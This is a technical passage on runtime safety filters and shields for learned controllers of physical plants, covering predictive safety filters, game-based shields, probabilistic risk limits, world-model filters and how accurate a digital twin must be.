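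Suppose the filter has found a plan u₀, …, uₙ₋₁ that takes the plant through the states x₁, …, xₙ. The plant carries out u₀ and arrives at x₁. Dropping u₀, keeping the other actions, and appending the action that the terminal controller would take in xₙ gives a plan for the next cycle. The kept actions lead through x₂, …, xₙ, which already met the conditions. The appended action is within the plant's limits and leads from xₙ to another state in the terminal set because that set is invariant. The shifted plan is therefore valid.

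The solver will often find a plan that begins closer to the AI controller's new proposal. The proposal can't make the problem unsolvable, because it appears only in the distance to be minimised, not in the conditions. By induction, a plant that starts with a valid plan always has one, so it never leaves the safe set.

Engineers have to do part of this work offline. They must find the terminal set and terminal controller, prove that the set is invariant and lies inside the tightened limits, and make sure the plant starts in a state with a valid plan. As with shielding, they don't need to compute the recoverable set.

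Wabersich and Zeilinger's design procedure starts from a linear approximation of the plant and uses convex optimisation to find a large ellipsoid, xᵀPx ≤ c, and a linear controller for it. A second optimisation then searches the nonlinear model for a state inside the ellipsoid from which the plant would leave it under that controller. If it finds one, the engineers shrink the ellipsoid and repeat the search. Because the search can miss such a state, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest running it from many random starting points, which makes a mistake unlikely but doesn't prove that no such state exists.

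The 2018 version of the filter has a weaker condition on the terminal set. The plant may leave the set again, provided that the terminal controller keeps it in the safe set from then on. In one test, the terminal set consists of states in which a pendulum is within 30 degrees of straight down and turning at no more than 30 degrees a second, with the motor off. A pendulum released at 30 degrees soon turns faster than that, so the set isn't invariant, but the pendulum never comes near its real limits.

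With such a set, appending one more action may not give a valid plan. If the filter finds no full-length plan, it searches for one that is a cycle shorter, and the rest of the old plan always qualifies. If this happens every cycle, the plan runs out just as the plant reaches the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

### How far ahead the plan must reach

Suppose every plan must end with the cart parked, and the horizon is five cycles of 0.1 s. Braking at 1 m/s² for 0.5 s slows the cart by at most 0.5 m/s, so no valid plan exists at a higher speed, even if the wall is 100 m away. In steady driving the limit is only 0.4 m/s, because the AI controller's action takes up the first cycle and the cart must be able to stop in the other four. To cruise at 1 m/s, the cart needs a horizon of 11 cycles.

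A larger terminal set also raises the limit. The engineers could add every state in which the gap to the wall is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2b), since full braking keeps the cart in this set. A horizon of one cycle is then enough at any speed. However, this terminal set is the cart's whole recoverable set, and engineers can seldom compute the recoverable set of a more complicated plant. They usually have to use a small terminal set that they can prove invariant and a horizon long enough to reach it.

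### What a search adds to a fixed backup

A predictive safety filter accepts every action that shielding accepts, provided both use the same model and terminal set and the horizon is long enough for the whole backup manoeuvre. This is because the proposed action followed by the backup manoeuvre is itself a valid plan. Kim and colleagues did not include this filter in their comparison, but they rank filters by their "filter-inactive set", the states in which a filter does not change the proposed action. By that measure, a predictive filter with a perfect solver is never worse than shielding.

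The predictive filter can do much better than shielding, for example at the aisle, where shielding halts the cart. With a horizon of 2.2 s, the filter can find the same crossing manoeuvre as gatekeeper. Unlike gatekeeper, it computes every action after the first itself, so the twin has to model only the cart, not the AI controller.

But a search, unlike a simulation, can miss a better plan. The terminal set has two separate parts, one on each side of the aisle. Solvers for nonlinear problems usually start from a guess and improve it step by step, so a solver that starts from a plan to stop before the aisle may never find the plan that ends beyond it. The cart then waits safely at the edge, as it would with shielding, and the extra computing has gained nothing. The engineers could have the solver try one guess for each side, which would take about twice the computing. The solving time also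 varies from cycle to cycle, whereas simulating a fixed manoeuvre takes about the same time each time.

### Leaving room for model error

In the opening example, the cart's plan ends with its bumper touching the wall, which is acceptable only if the twin is perfect. Suppose the twin's prediction of the cart's position can be wrong by up to 2 mm per cycle. Over 11 cycles the errors could add up to 22 mm, so the plan would have to stop the cart at least that far from the wall. But the cart measures its position and replans every cycle, so it can correct part of each error. If it can halve any deviation from its planned path in each cycle, the total deviation never exceeds 4 mm.

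Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) build this into the filter with a formula. They scale each limit to 1 and require the planned value at step i to be at most 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r)

The number r lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a plant that takes many cycles to return to its planned path. Engineers choose ε, which must be large enough to cover the model's error in one cycle. At step 0 the margin is zero, so the AI controller's own action may use the full range. Later actions in the plan must leave some braking power unused for corrections.

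The growing margin also restores the proof of recursive feasibility. When the filter shifts the old plan, each planned state moves one step closer to the present, where the limit is looser by rⁱε. This extra room offsets the deviation caused by the last cycle's error. The proof depends on a reliable bound on the error, which has to come from measurements on the plant.

A single error bound for all conditions is too cautious where the model is accurate, and a model fitted to data is usually most accurate where the plant has spent most of its time. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore use a probabilistic model. They calculate from the data how likely different values of the model's parameters are, and from this how large the error could be for each state and action. The plan may only pass through conditions in which the possible error is small enough. As the plant produces more data, the filter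 allows the plant to move further from familiar conditions.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's theorem states that the plant stays safe for the whole run with a probability the engineers choose. Unlike in Li and Bastani's method, the risk of failure doesn't build up with every cycle, because the model contains no fresh random disturbance. If the real parameters lie in the likely range, the plant is safe throughout. However, the constants in the theorem are hard to calculate, so Wabersich and Zeilinger set the margins by experiment and checked them on models sampled from the fitted distribution.

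They tested the filter in two simulations. In the first, a learning program had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright (180 degrees) without going past 190. The filter's model started with ten data points from near the hanging position, and for 120 attempts the filter allowed only cautious movements. With the 18,000 measurements from those attempts, it allowed a full swing-up.

In the second, a quadrotor had to approach a landing point 0.2 m above the ground without dropping below 0.175 m or moving vertically at more than 1 m/s. The chosen settings reduce the speed limit to about 0.8 m/s by the end of each 20-step plan. The quadrotor hit the ground many times in 240 attempts without the filter, but never broke a limit with it. Training heavily penalised the learning program whenever the filter changed an action, and the final controller never triggered the filter.

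The chosen safety probabilities were 95% for the pendulum and 90% for the quadrotor. A dangerous plant would need a much higher probability, which would widen the error regions and make the filter more restrictive.

### When no plan exists

An unexpected disturbance can leave the plant in a state from which no valid plan exists. Suppose a falling pallet knocks the cart sideways, so that every possible plan takes it over the edge of its lane by at least 3 cm. The solver then returns nothing when the cart most needs an instruction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a safety filter's requirements. The cart can keep following the previous plan if the solver has merely run out of time, but if something has pushed the cart off course, that plan starts from the wrong position.

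Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 paper deals with this by letting the program exceed each state limit by an amount called slack. The program must still obey the limits on the actions, because these are physical limits of equipment such as motors. In each cycle, the program first finds the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible. It then finds the action closest to the AI controller's proposal that needs no more slack than that. The first calculation depends only on the plant's state, so it can run while the AI controller is still computing its proposal.

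Slack alone doesn't guarantee that the plant returns to safety. Suppose the best plan crosses the lane edge by 30 mm in its seventh step. One cycle later, the same crossing is in the sixth step and is still 30 mm, so the total slack may not have fallen. Engineers can fix this by requiring slightly more clearance at each later step, for example 1 mm more. The crossing then needs 37 mm of slack in the seventh step but 36 mm in the sixth, so repeating the old plan reduces the total. For plans that can't reach the terminal set in time, the engineers also need a barrier function whose value the terminal controller can reduce even when the plant starts some distance outside the set.

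With both additions, the smallest total slack is a control barrier function, which Wabersich and Zeilinger call a predictive control barrier function. This minimum is zero if some plan meets all the tightened limits, and it falls in every cycle where it is positive. They prove that the plant converges to the states where this minimum is zero if the plant starts within a certain region around those states and nothing disturbs it again.

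In one of their simulations, a car with a target speed of 5 m/s must stay within 2 m of the centre line and within 45 degrees of its direction. The program plans 50 steps of 0.05 s. They started the car at the outermost points of the surrounding region, some well outside the limits, and it recovered every time.

How useful such a recovery is depends on the limit. If the owner has set a temperature limit far below the point where anything melts, the plant can exceed it briefly and come back. If the limit is a wall, there is no such margin, and a soft constraint can only make the cart's collision as gentle as the plan allows.

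### Replacing the search with a learned function

Solving two optimisation problems per cycle may take too long for a fast plant. Since the total slack changes continuously with the state, engineers can compute it offline for many states and train a neural network to approximate it. The twin then predicts only one cycle ahead, and the filter evaluates the network at the predicted state. The network's value must stay at zero if the plant is currently safe, and must fall if it is already positive. The filter lets the proposed action through unchanged if it passes this test, and otherwise looks for the closest action that does.

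Wabersich and Zeilinger propose this shortcut but don't test it, and it loses the guarantee because their theorem covers only the exact function. If the network outputs zero where the true value is positive, the filter can let the plant drift into a state without a valid plan, and the filter has no stored plan to fall back on. Engineers could try to verify the network as they would a neural barrier certificate, but the same limits on network size would apply.

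*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) also aims to avoid nonlinear optimisation at runtime. It trains a value function on trajectories that only just stay within the limits, then uses it in a quadratic program that is quick to solve. The paper applies this method to a filter for human drivers whose cars are close to losing grip on the road.

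### A miniature racing car

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test on real hardware, using a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 0.8 m wide. Cameras tracked the car's position, and a laptop updated the plan 80 times a second, looking 60 steps (0.75 s) ahead. The model accounted for how tyres lose grip in fast corners.

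Each plan had to end with the car close to the centre line and driving forwards at a steady speed, rather than stopped. The steering angle this requires depends on how sharply the track bends, so Tearle and colleagues computed one ellipsoid and one linear controller that work for 21 curvatures. They then searched the nonlinear model for a failure at any curvature in between, and found none in a thousand searches from random starting points.

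A person first drove the car with a joystick, sometimes deliberately failing to turn or swerving towards the edge, and the filter kept the car on the track. Then a neural network with three layers of 64 neurons learned to drive by imitating a predictive racing controller. In the first round of training, its steering would have cut corners, and the filter had to correct it repeatedly. A few rounds later, the filter made almost no major corrections.

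The experiment shows that the method can keep up with a fast machine and that one filter can work equally well for a person and a neural network. The safety proof doesn't fully cover the car, though. The terminal set is invariant only while the curvature stays constant, so the proof doesn't hold where one bend meets the next. Tearle and colleagues also softened the track limits and the terminal condition so that the solver would always find a solution. They published plots of individual drives but no count of runs or failures, so the filter's reliability is unknown.

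### When the model is a neural network

The racing car's model came from textbook physics, which is not available for every plant. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) learn the model from data alone. Their filter, UPSi, uses five neural networks that each predict the next state and how much random noise to expect. The predictions agree where the networks had enough training data and differ where they didn't.

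The filter turns the networks' disagreement into a certainty score between 0 and 1. The score is the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the disagreement. A plan may only pass through states and actions with a high enough score. Without this rule, the solver could choose a plan that looks safe only because the networks are wrong about it. For each step, the program also computes an ellipsoid around the planned state that contains every state the noise could lead to, and the whole ellipsoid has to meet the limits.

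Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain all possible states if the networks' average predictions are correct wherever the score is high and the networks don't underestimate the noise. When tested on a pole balanced on a cart, 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the ellipsoids. They also prove recursive feasibility by shifting the old plan, but must also assume that the new ellipsoids are never larger than the old ones.

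The version they tested on learning tasks leaves out several parts of the theory, including the allowance for approximating the networks by straight lines, so the formal guarantees no longer hold. They compared it with XMPSC, a 2024 filter that also uses several networks but has no certainty rule. They tested each filter in eight training runs on each of three simulated systems.

| System | State numbers | Steps planned | No plan found, UPSi | No plan found, XMPSC | Solving time, UPSi | Solving time, XMPSC |
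|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10 | 0.04% of steps | 0.56% | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 15 | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27–1.7 s | 0.41–9.1 s |
| Drone | 12 | 9 | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10–26 s | 4.7–37 s |

The AI controllers broke fewer limits with UPSi than with XMPSC, especially for the pole and the drone, and they learned their tasks about as well as they did without a filter. UPSi also intervened far more often. In the evaluation runs, it changed 81% to 100% of the drone's actions, compared with at most 39% for XMPSC, although many of these changes may have been tiny.

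Two details would be unacceptable in a real facility. The drone's ellipsoids were sized to hold only 40% of the outcomes the networks predicted. The filter also passed the AI controller's action through unchecked if the solver kept failing until the stored plan ran out. Frauenknecht and colleagues did this because they had enlarged the terminal set using data, so the terminal controller might not have worked everywhere in it. A plant owner would have to keep a smaller terminal set in which the terminal controller is known to work.

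The solving times are an even greater obstacle. A drone can't wait 10 s for its next command, and Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that only the pendulum's filter is close to real-time use, at up to 25 actions a second. The racing car's filter planned 60 steps ahead and had 12.5 ms for each update. Its solver only refined the previous plan in each cycle, so the comparison isn't exact. The difference is still large enough to suggest that an owner with a good physical model of the plant should use that model in the filter, even if the AI controller learned from data.

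## Shields computed from finite or learned models

If a plant has a finite number of states, engineers can avoid solving an optimisation problem in every cycle. They work out beforehand which actions are safe in each state and store the answers in a table, so the filter only has to look up the current state. Computer scientists call such a filter a shield. (Bastani's model predictive shielding has a similar name but simulates a backup manoeuvre in every cycle.)

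*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The shield has to work from the first trial, before the program has learned anything, so its guarantee can't depend on that learning.

### Safety as a game

The cart's track consists of cells, and time runs in steps. The state consists of the gap, the number of free cells between the cart and the wall, and the speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step, the controller raises the speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one, and the cart then moves at the new speed. The floor is wet, so a moving cart may slide one extra cell. The cart crashes if it moves farther than the gap.

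Engineers treat this as a game between the controller and its environment, here the wet floor. The controller picks an action, and the environment responds with one of the possible outcomes. The controller wins if the cart never crashes. Treating the floor as an opponent makes the guarantee cover every outcome.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard algorithm, which works backwards from the unsafe states. In each round, it marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the controller does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a crash or an already marked state. It stops when a round marks no new states. The table shows the round in which the algorithm marks each state of the cart.

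| Speed | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 | Gap 5 | Gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Round 1 | Round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 | Safe | Safe |

At speed 2, the controller can at best brake to speed 1, and the cart may then cover two cells, so a gap of 0 or 1 is too short. At speed 3, a braking cart may cover three cells, so gaps of 0 to 2 are too short. In round 2, the algorithm also rules out speed 3 with a gap of 3 or 4, because the cart could slide three cells and end at speed 2 with a gap of 0 or 1. It rules out no more states in round 3. The remaining 21 states form the winning region, the largest set in which any controller could keep this cart safe.

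The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. At speed 1 with a gap of 4, accelerating to speed 2 could move the cart three cells and leave a gap of 1, so the shield blocks it. With a gap of 5, it allows the same action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield of this kind blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation while behaving as the model allows. Shields based on an ellipsoid or a fixed backup manoeuvre, by contrast, often block harmless actions.

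The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the game, which grows exponentially with the number of carts. Ten such carts on one floor have 28¹⁰ joint states, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle billions of states, and they recommend leaving out of the model everything irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide free software that computes shields and connects them to standard learning programs. The software lists every state explicitly, so for now it works only for small state spaces.

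### A water tank with a slow valve

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

The shield has to track how long ago the valve moved, so the engineers combine the timing rule and the tank model into one game with 602 states. The solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules, though the specification doesn't state it. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres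 before a closed valve may open again.

The tank may run dry if a pipe bursts and drains 5 litres a second, more than the model allows. In the game, the controller wins as soon as the plant does something the model rules out, because otherwise no controller could win. An operator can still use such an event as an alarm, since it proves the model wrong.

### Masking actions or replacing them

A shield can act before or after the AI controller chooses an action. Masking removes unsafe actions from the options, and the controller picks from the rest. Replacement lets the controller propose any action and substitutes a safe one if the proposal is unsafe.

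With masking, the AI controller still chooses among the safe actions, but its software must accept a list of forbidden ones. Replacement works with any controller, including one that is already trained. The shield can substitute a fixed action, such as braking, or the highest-ranked safe action if the controller ranks its options.

Replacing actions also complicates learning. If the controller proposes "accelerate" and the shield makes the cart brake, the training program has to decide which action earned the reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the plant carried out. But the pole-balancing networks that Phan and colleagues trained only on replacements failed in every run without their switch. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the unsafe proposal, but they point out that the final controller may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay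 on after training.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared controllers trained under a mask with controllers given a replacement shield only after training. The masked controllers performed better because they had learned the best strategy available within the shield's limits, whereas the others had sometimes learned a strategy whose actions the shield kept replacing. An owner who can choose should therefore put the shield in place before training.

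### Limiting the probability of harm

For some plants no action is completely safe. If any sensor might fail at any moment, the backward algorithm may mark every state as dangerous, leaving the shield no action to allow. Engineers then give each outcome a probability and compute each action's risk, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps if the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, Pranger and Könighofer's software allows the least risky ones.

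Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushes off course 5% of the time. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it took the shorter route between the buildings and stayed slightly farther from the walls than it did without a shield.

As with Li and Bastani's filter, though, the risk adds up over time. A shield with a 5% threshold allows every shortcut that has a 5% risk of a crash, because the drone could fly safely afterwards. After 20 such shortcuts, the chance of at least one crash is 64%.

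*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit for every controller and never interfere with a controller that already meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 50%, a coin toss sends the plant left or right, and each side offers one disastrous action. A controller that takes the disastrous action on only one side meets the limit, whichever side that is. To avoid interfering with any such controller, the shield must allow both actions, but then a controller that takes the disastrous action on both sides is certain to cause a disaster.

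A shield that enforces a total limit must therefore block some harmless controllers. Heck and colleagues build shields that take the plant's history into account and allow more as they process more recorded runs, while still staying within the limit. In their tests, these shields were much less restrictive than the other safe shields, but they can need very large logs.

### Looking ahead for the best safe action

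A replacement shield that always brakes keeps the cart safe but doesn't help it reach its destination. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (November 2025) proposed a shield that simulates the next few steps to find the most useful safe action. Their AI controller uses Dyna-Q, a learning algorithm that keeps a table of the total reward it expects from each action in each state and a model that records what each action led to. They assume engineers have already supplied the safe actions for every state.

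In every step, the shield does the following:

1. Check whether the AI controller's preferred actions stay safe over the prediction horizon, whatever the plant does. If they do, propose the first one and go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, copy the part of the reward table that covers the states within reach. Simulate actions from randomly chosen states among them, replace every unsafe one with a safe one, and update the copy with the simulated rewards.
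3. Propose the action with the highest value in the copy, or occasionally a random one.
4. Compare the proposal with the list of safe actions, replace it if it isn't there, and carry out the result.

The safety proof needs only step 4. If the learned model leaves out a wall or the rewards are wrong, the agent may take a detour or stand still, but it can't take an action that isn't on the list of safe actions. If the list is wrong, more simulation won't correct it. The learned model is a small digital twin, since the algorithm updates it after every real step. The guarantee, however, depends entirely on the model used to compute the list, which the algorithm does not update.

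Jin and colleagues tested the shield in two small grids, in which an agent moves one cell at a time or stops. In the first, new obstacles block the route the agent learned in training. In the second, a gate that was always open in training stays shut until the third step. With a horizon of 0, the check covers only the next step, and each increase of 1 adds another step. The table gives path length as a multiple of the shortest possible path, averaged over several starting cells.

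| Method | New obstacles: path length | New obstacles: time per step | Closed gate: path length | Closed gate: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Crashed | – | Crashed | – |
| No shield, retrained in the changed grid | 1.000 | 0.718 s | 1.354 | 0.729 s |
| Shield that always stops | Never arrived | – | 1.000 | 0.747 s |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | Never arrived | – | 1.073 | 0.862 s |
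| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 s | 1.058 | 0.936 s |
| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 s | 1.050 | 0.965 s |

The simple shield stopped the agent at the new obstacles and kept it there. With the predictive shield at a horizon of 0, the agent was still circling the same few cells after 30 steps. A horizon of 1 was enough to get it round the obstacles. Increasing the horizon to 2 shortened the path by less than 2% and made each step take about 50% longer. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining excess length to the occasional random actions. The retrained agent needed about 0.7 s per step without look-ahead, so much of the time in the table is probably overhead from the test software.

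Stopping happened to be the best response at the gate. If the gate stayed shut until the seventh step or later, a detour would be quicker, but an agent with the simple shield would still wait. The predictive shield treats the gate as permanently shut, so it sends the agent on a detour, then turns it back when the gate opens. From one starting cell, this took 9 steps, compared with 13 for the retrained agent.

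These grids contain no freely moving obstacles. An obstacle that can move one cell per step, or stay still, may be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. Jin and colleagues point out that 25 cells are more than half of their grids, and a hard guarantee requires the agent to avoid them all. One such obstacle would matter much less on a warehouse floor of 100 by 100 cells, but it could be in any of 221 cells after ten steps, and a busy floor has many obstacles.

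### Agents that stay safe but never finish

A shield can keep a facility safe while it does nothing, because a cart that never moves is safe. Enforcing progress is harder because a cart that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive. Könighofer and colleagues explain that whenever a shield intervenes to force progress, it may be too early, since the AI controller might have made that progress by itself.

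Jin and colleagues rely on random safe actions to free a stuck agent eventually. A facility could instead set a deadline, such as "arrive within 30 minutes." Unlike "arrive eventually," this is a safety rule, because a late cart breaks it at a definite moment. Engineers can add the deadline to the game, and the shield will then also block actions that could make the cart late. This works only if the environment can't hold the cart up indefinitely, for example by blocking the only aisle.

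### Learning the model from data

Writing the finite model takes expertise, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues let the program build the model from its own experience. The first shield allows every action. After each batch of trials, an algorithm merges situations that seem to behave alike into a finite model and computes a new shield from it. The shields improve as data accumulate, but the early ones can't prevent accidents that are not yet in the model.

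Camera images have far too many possible values for such a table. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that list will change. New images update the latent state at every step, so the world model also qualifies as a digital twin. The approach builds on latent shielding, a 2022 method that simulated about 15 steps ahead. It adds a second network that estimates the danger beyond that point, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps.

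At every step, the program simulates 512 possible futures that start with the proposed action and continue with the AI controller in charge. The action passes if at least 99% of them contain no violation. Otherwise, a learned backup controller acts. Unlike the filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre, this test doesn't show that the backup would work. It also has no terminal set to extend safety beyond the horizon.

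The share of simulated futures that are safe is evidence about the real plant only if the world model is accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that in every state, the model's probability for any next-step event is within ε/n of the true one, where ε is the permitted error in the estimated risk and n is the number of steps. Under this assumption, the guarantee becomes a statistical bound. With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the model's next-step probabilities may be wrong by at most 0.3 percentage points. Even then, 512 simulated futures give only 75% confidence under their formula, and 99% would take about 1,300.

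The paper calls its accuracy assumption strong, and its theorem for finite plants shows how strong. In the cart's grid, where an action has at most two outcomes, the program would have to try each action in each state a few million times to guarantee that accuracy. This number is conservative, and fewer trials would probably be enough, but nobody could say how many.

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) tested the method on simulated robots that steer by camera. At first the AI controller kept heading for a forbidden area while the shield kept braking, so they penalised unsafe behaviour during training. In the easiest task, the shielded robot then broke the safety rule 9,354 times in a million frames, averaged over five runs. A similar learning program with a penalty but no shield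 broke it 24,996 times and scored slightly higher on the task. The reduction is large, but one violation in every 107 frames would be intolerable on a real plant. The shield also has to be trained in a simulator, because it learns what is dangerous from accidents.

### Safety filters inside a world model

More recent filters learn in advance which latent states are beyond recovery. *AnySafe* (2025) describes such a filter as a value function, which measures how close the robot is to inevitable failure, and a policy that steers the robot away from failure. Both learn from futures that the world model simulates. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) warn that switching abruptly to the safety policy can disrupt the robot's task, and that the usual training produces value functions unsuited to gentler corrections.

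A value function learned inside a faulty model inherits the model's faults. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Earlier filters let the car hit an obstacle. One of them looks for disagreement among several networks, but the networks all made similar wrong predictions. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the next observation. When the error grew in the slippery zone, the filter widened its margin, acted on the worst state within it, and steered the car away in time.

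Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the margin, which isn't the same as limiting crashes. It also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded runs that set the largest permitted margin, which roughly means that all the runs come from the same conditions. A slippery zone that appears after calibration violates that requirement, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where the filter is most useful.

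Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use exchangeability to limit how often a safety filter passes unsafe actions. They collect actions known to be unsafe, record the filter's danger score for each, and set the threshold so that a new unsafe action passes with at most a chosen probability δ. This works even with a poor filter, but a poor filter refuses more safe actions. For example, if a clear path and a blocked one produce the same latent state, the filter has to refuse both. In their navigation test, the filter that refused the fewest safe actions used a separate network trained only to recognise danger.

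To limit the chance of missing an unsafe action to δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 examples of unsafe actions. That is 99 examples for a 1% chance and 999,999 for a one-in-a-million chance. No plant owner can collect that many on the plant. A simulator can produce them, but the bound then holds only if unsafe actions in the simulator are exchangeable with those on the plant.

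## How accurate the twin must be

Proofs, switches, filters and shields all rely on a model of the plant. How closely that model must match the plant depends on what kind of error it contains and where the safety argument uses the model.

The cart whose brakes had weakened from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s² hit the wall at about 0.5 m/s. Its switch had let it accelerate from 1 m/s at a gap of 0.71 m, but with the weaker brakes it needed 0.86 m. An advance proof fails because of the same error. If engineers proved the AI controller safe for brakes of 1.0 m/s², and the controller leaves only as much room as the proof requires, the real cart hits the wall too.

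Whether the cart crashes also depends on what the AI controller does. If, at 0.71 m, the controller holds the cart's speed instead of accelerating, the cart hits the wall at 0.15 m/s. If it starts to brake fully at that point, the cart stops 8 cm short of the wall. A fleet can run for months on a wrong braking rate without an accident, so an accident-free record is weak evidence that the rate is right.

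### Four kinds of error

A wrong braking rate is the simplest error to describe and to correct. The table compares it with three others.

| Error | Example on the cart | Effect on an advance proof | Effect on a runtime filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² and the model has 1.0 | The proof fails wherever it needs more than 0.8 m/s² | Predicted stops are too short until the twin corrects the number |
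| Missing dynamics | The brakes respond after a delay that the model leaves out | The proof fails, and engineers have to change the equations | The prediction error varies with speed, so correcting one number is not enough |
| Wrong estimate of the state | The position sensor reads 5 cm too far from the wall | The proof holds only if it allows for sensor errors of that size | Each prediction starts in the wrong place until a better measurement arrives |
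| Event outside the model | A pallet falls into the cart's path | The proof does not cover the event | The filter can respond only if the sensors detect the pallet and the twin can represent it |

Dynamics missing from the twin are harder to correct than a wrong number because they can look like a wrong number. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tested a hydraulic unit on a car-brake test bench that takes 0.14 s to respond to a command. If the cart's brakes had the same delay and then delivered the full 1 m/s², a stop from 1 m/s would take 0.64 m instead of 0.5 m. A twin without a delay term could match that distance only by lowering its braking rate to 0.78 m/s².

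The corrected twin predicts the stopping distance correctly from 1 m/s but not from other speeds. From 0.5 m/s it predicts 16 cm, but the cart needs 19.5 cm. From 2 m/s its prediction is 28 cm too long. More measurements at 1 m/s would not reveal that its equation is wrong.

A twin that learns from data can miss a physical relationship. *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins* (Naeem and Seceleanu, 2025) tests a neural-network twin of a boiler and its burner against rules that any such boiler should obey. A model checker compares the twin's predictions with these rules in chosen scenarios. One rule requires the boiler's temperature to follow the burner's while the burner is below the boiling point, but in one run the burner cooled below that point and the predicted boiler temperature stayed flat. A filter that relied on this overestimate would be too cautious in preventing overheating,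 and would act too late if it had to keep the boiler above a minimum temperature. The method can find such errors only in the scenarios someone chooses to run.

### When the measurements are wrong

If the cart's position sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 5 cm, the cart is 0.66 m away when the filter receives a reading of 0.71 m. After accelerating for one cycle and then braking fully, the cart hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s, even with perfect brakes. In some plants, a sensor error of similar relative size has almost no effect.

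In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 zones in four buildings for 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller checked each zone's carbon dioxide reading and increased the ventilation by 80% if the reading had reached 1,000 parts per million (ppm). The readings contained noise, gaps and a randomly wandering drift with a standard deviation of 6 ppm a day. An otherwise identical controller received the true concentrations.

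The two controllers made different decisions 2.59% of the time with normal drift and 7.00% of the time with eight times the drift. These differences hardly affected the air. Under normal drift, both controllers left the concentration above 1,000 ppm about 41% of the time, compared with 48% without extra ventilation. Under eightfold drift, the time above 1,000 ppm still differed by only 0.2 percentage points, and energy use and comfort were nearly the same. Smoothing the readings made the decisions worse. Under normal drift, a controller that used the median of the last three readings made different decisions from the ideal one 6.31% of the time, because the median lags behind the true value.

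Much of this tolerance comes from how slowly the simulated air responds to a change in ventilation. The response takes about 45 minutes, so one wrong decision has little effect before the next one corrects it. Unnecessary and missed increases were also about equally common, so they cancelled out in the averages.

The building is synthetic, and Saad Saoud didn't calibrate it to a real one. The drift also averages zero, and Saad Saoud warns that a sensor with a constant offset might do more harm. Even the controller with perfect information exceeded the threshold 41% of the time, so the experiment can't show whether sensor errors would cause a controller to break a hard limit. It measures average comfort, but a safety filter has to prevent each violation, because a cart can't make up for one late stop by stopping early elsewhere.

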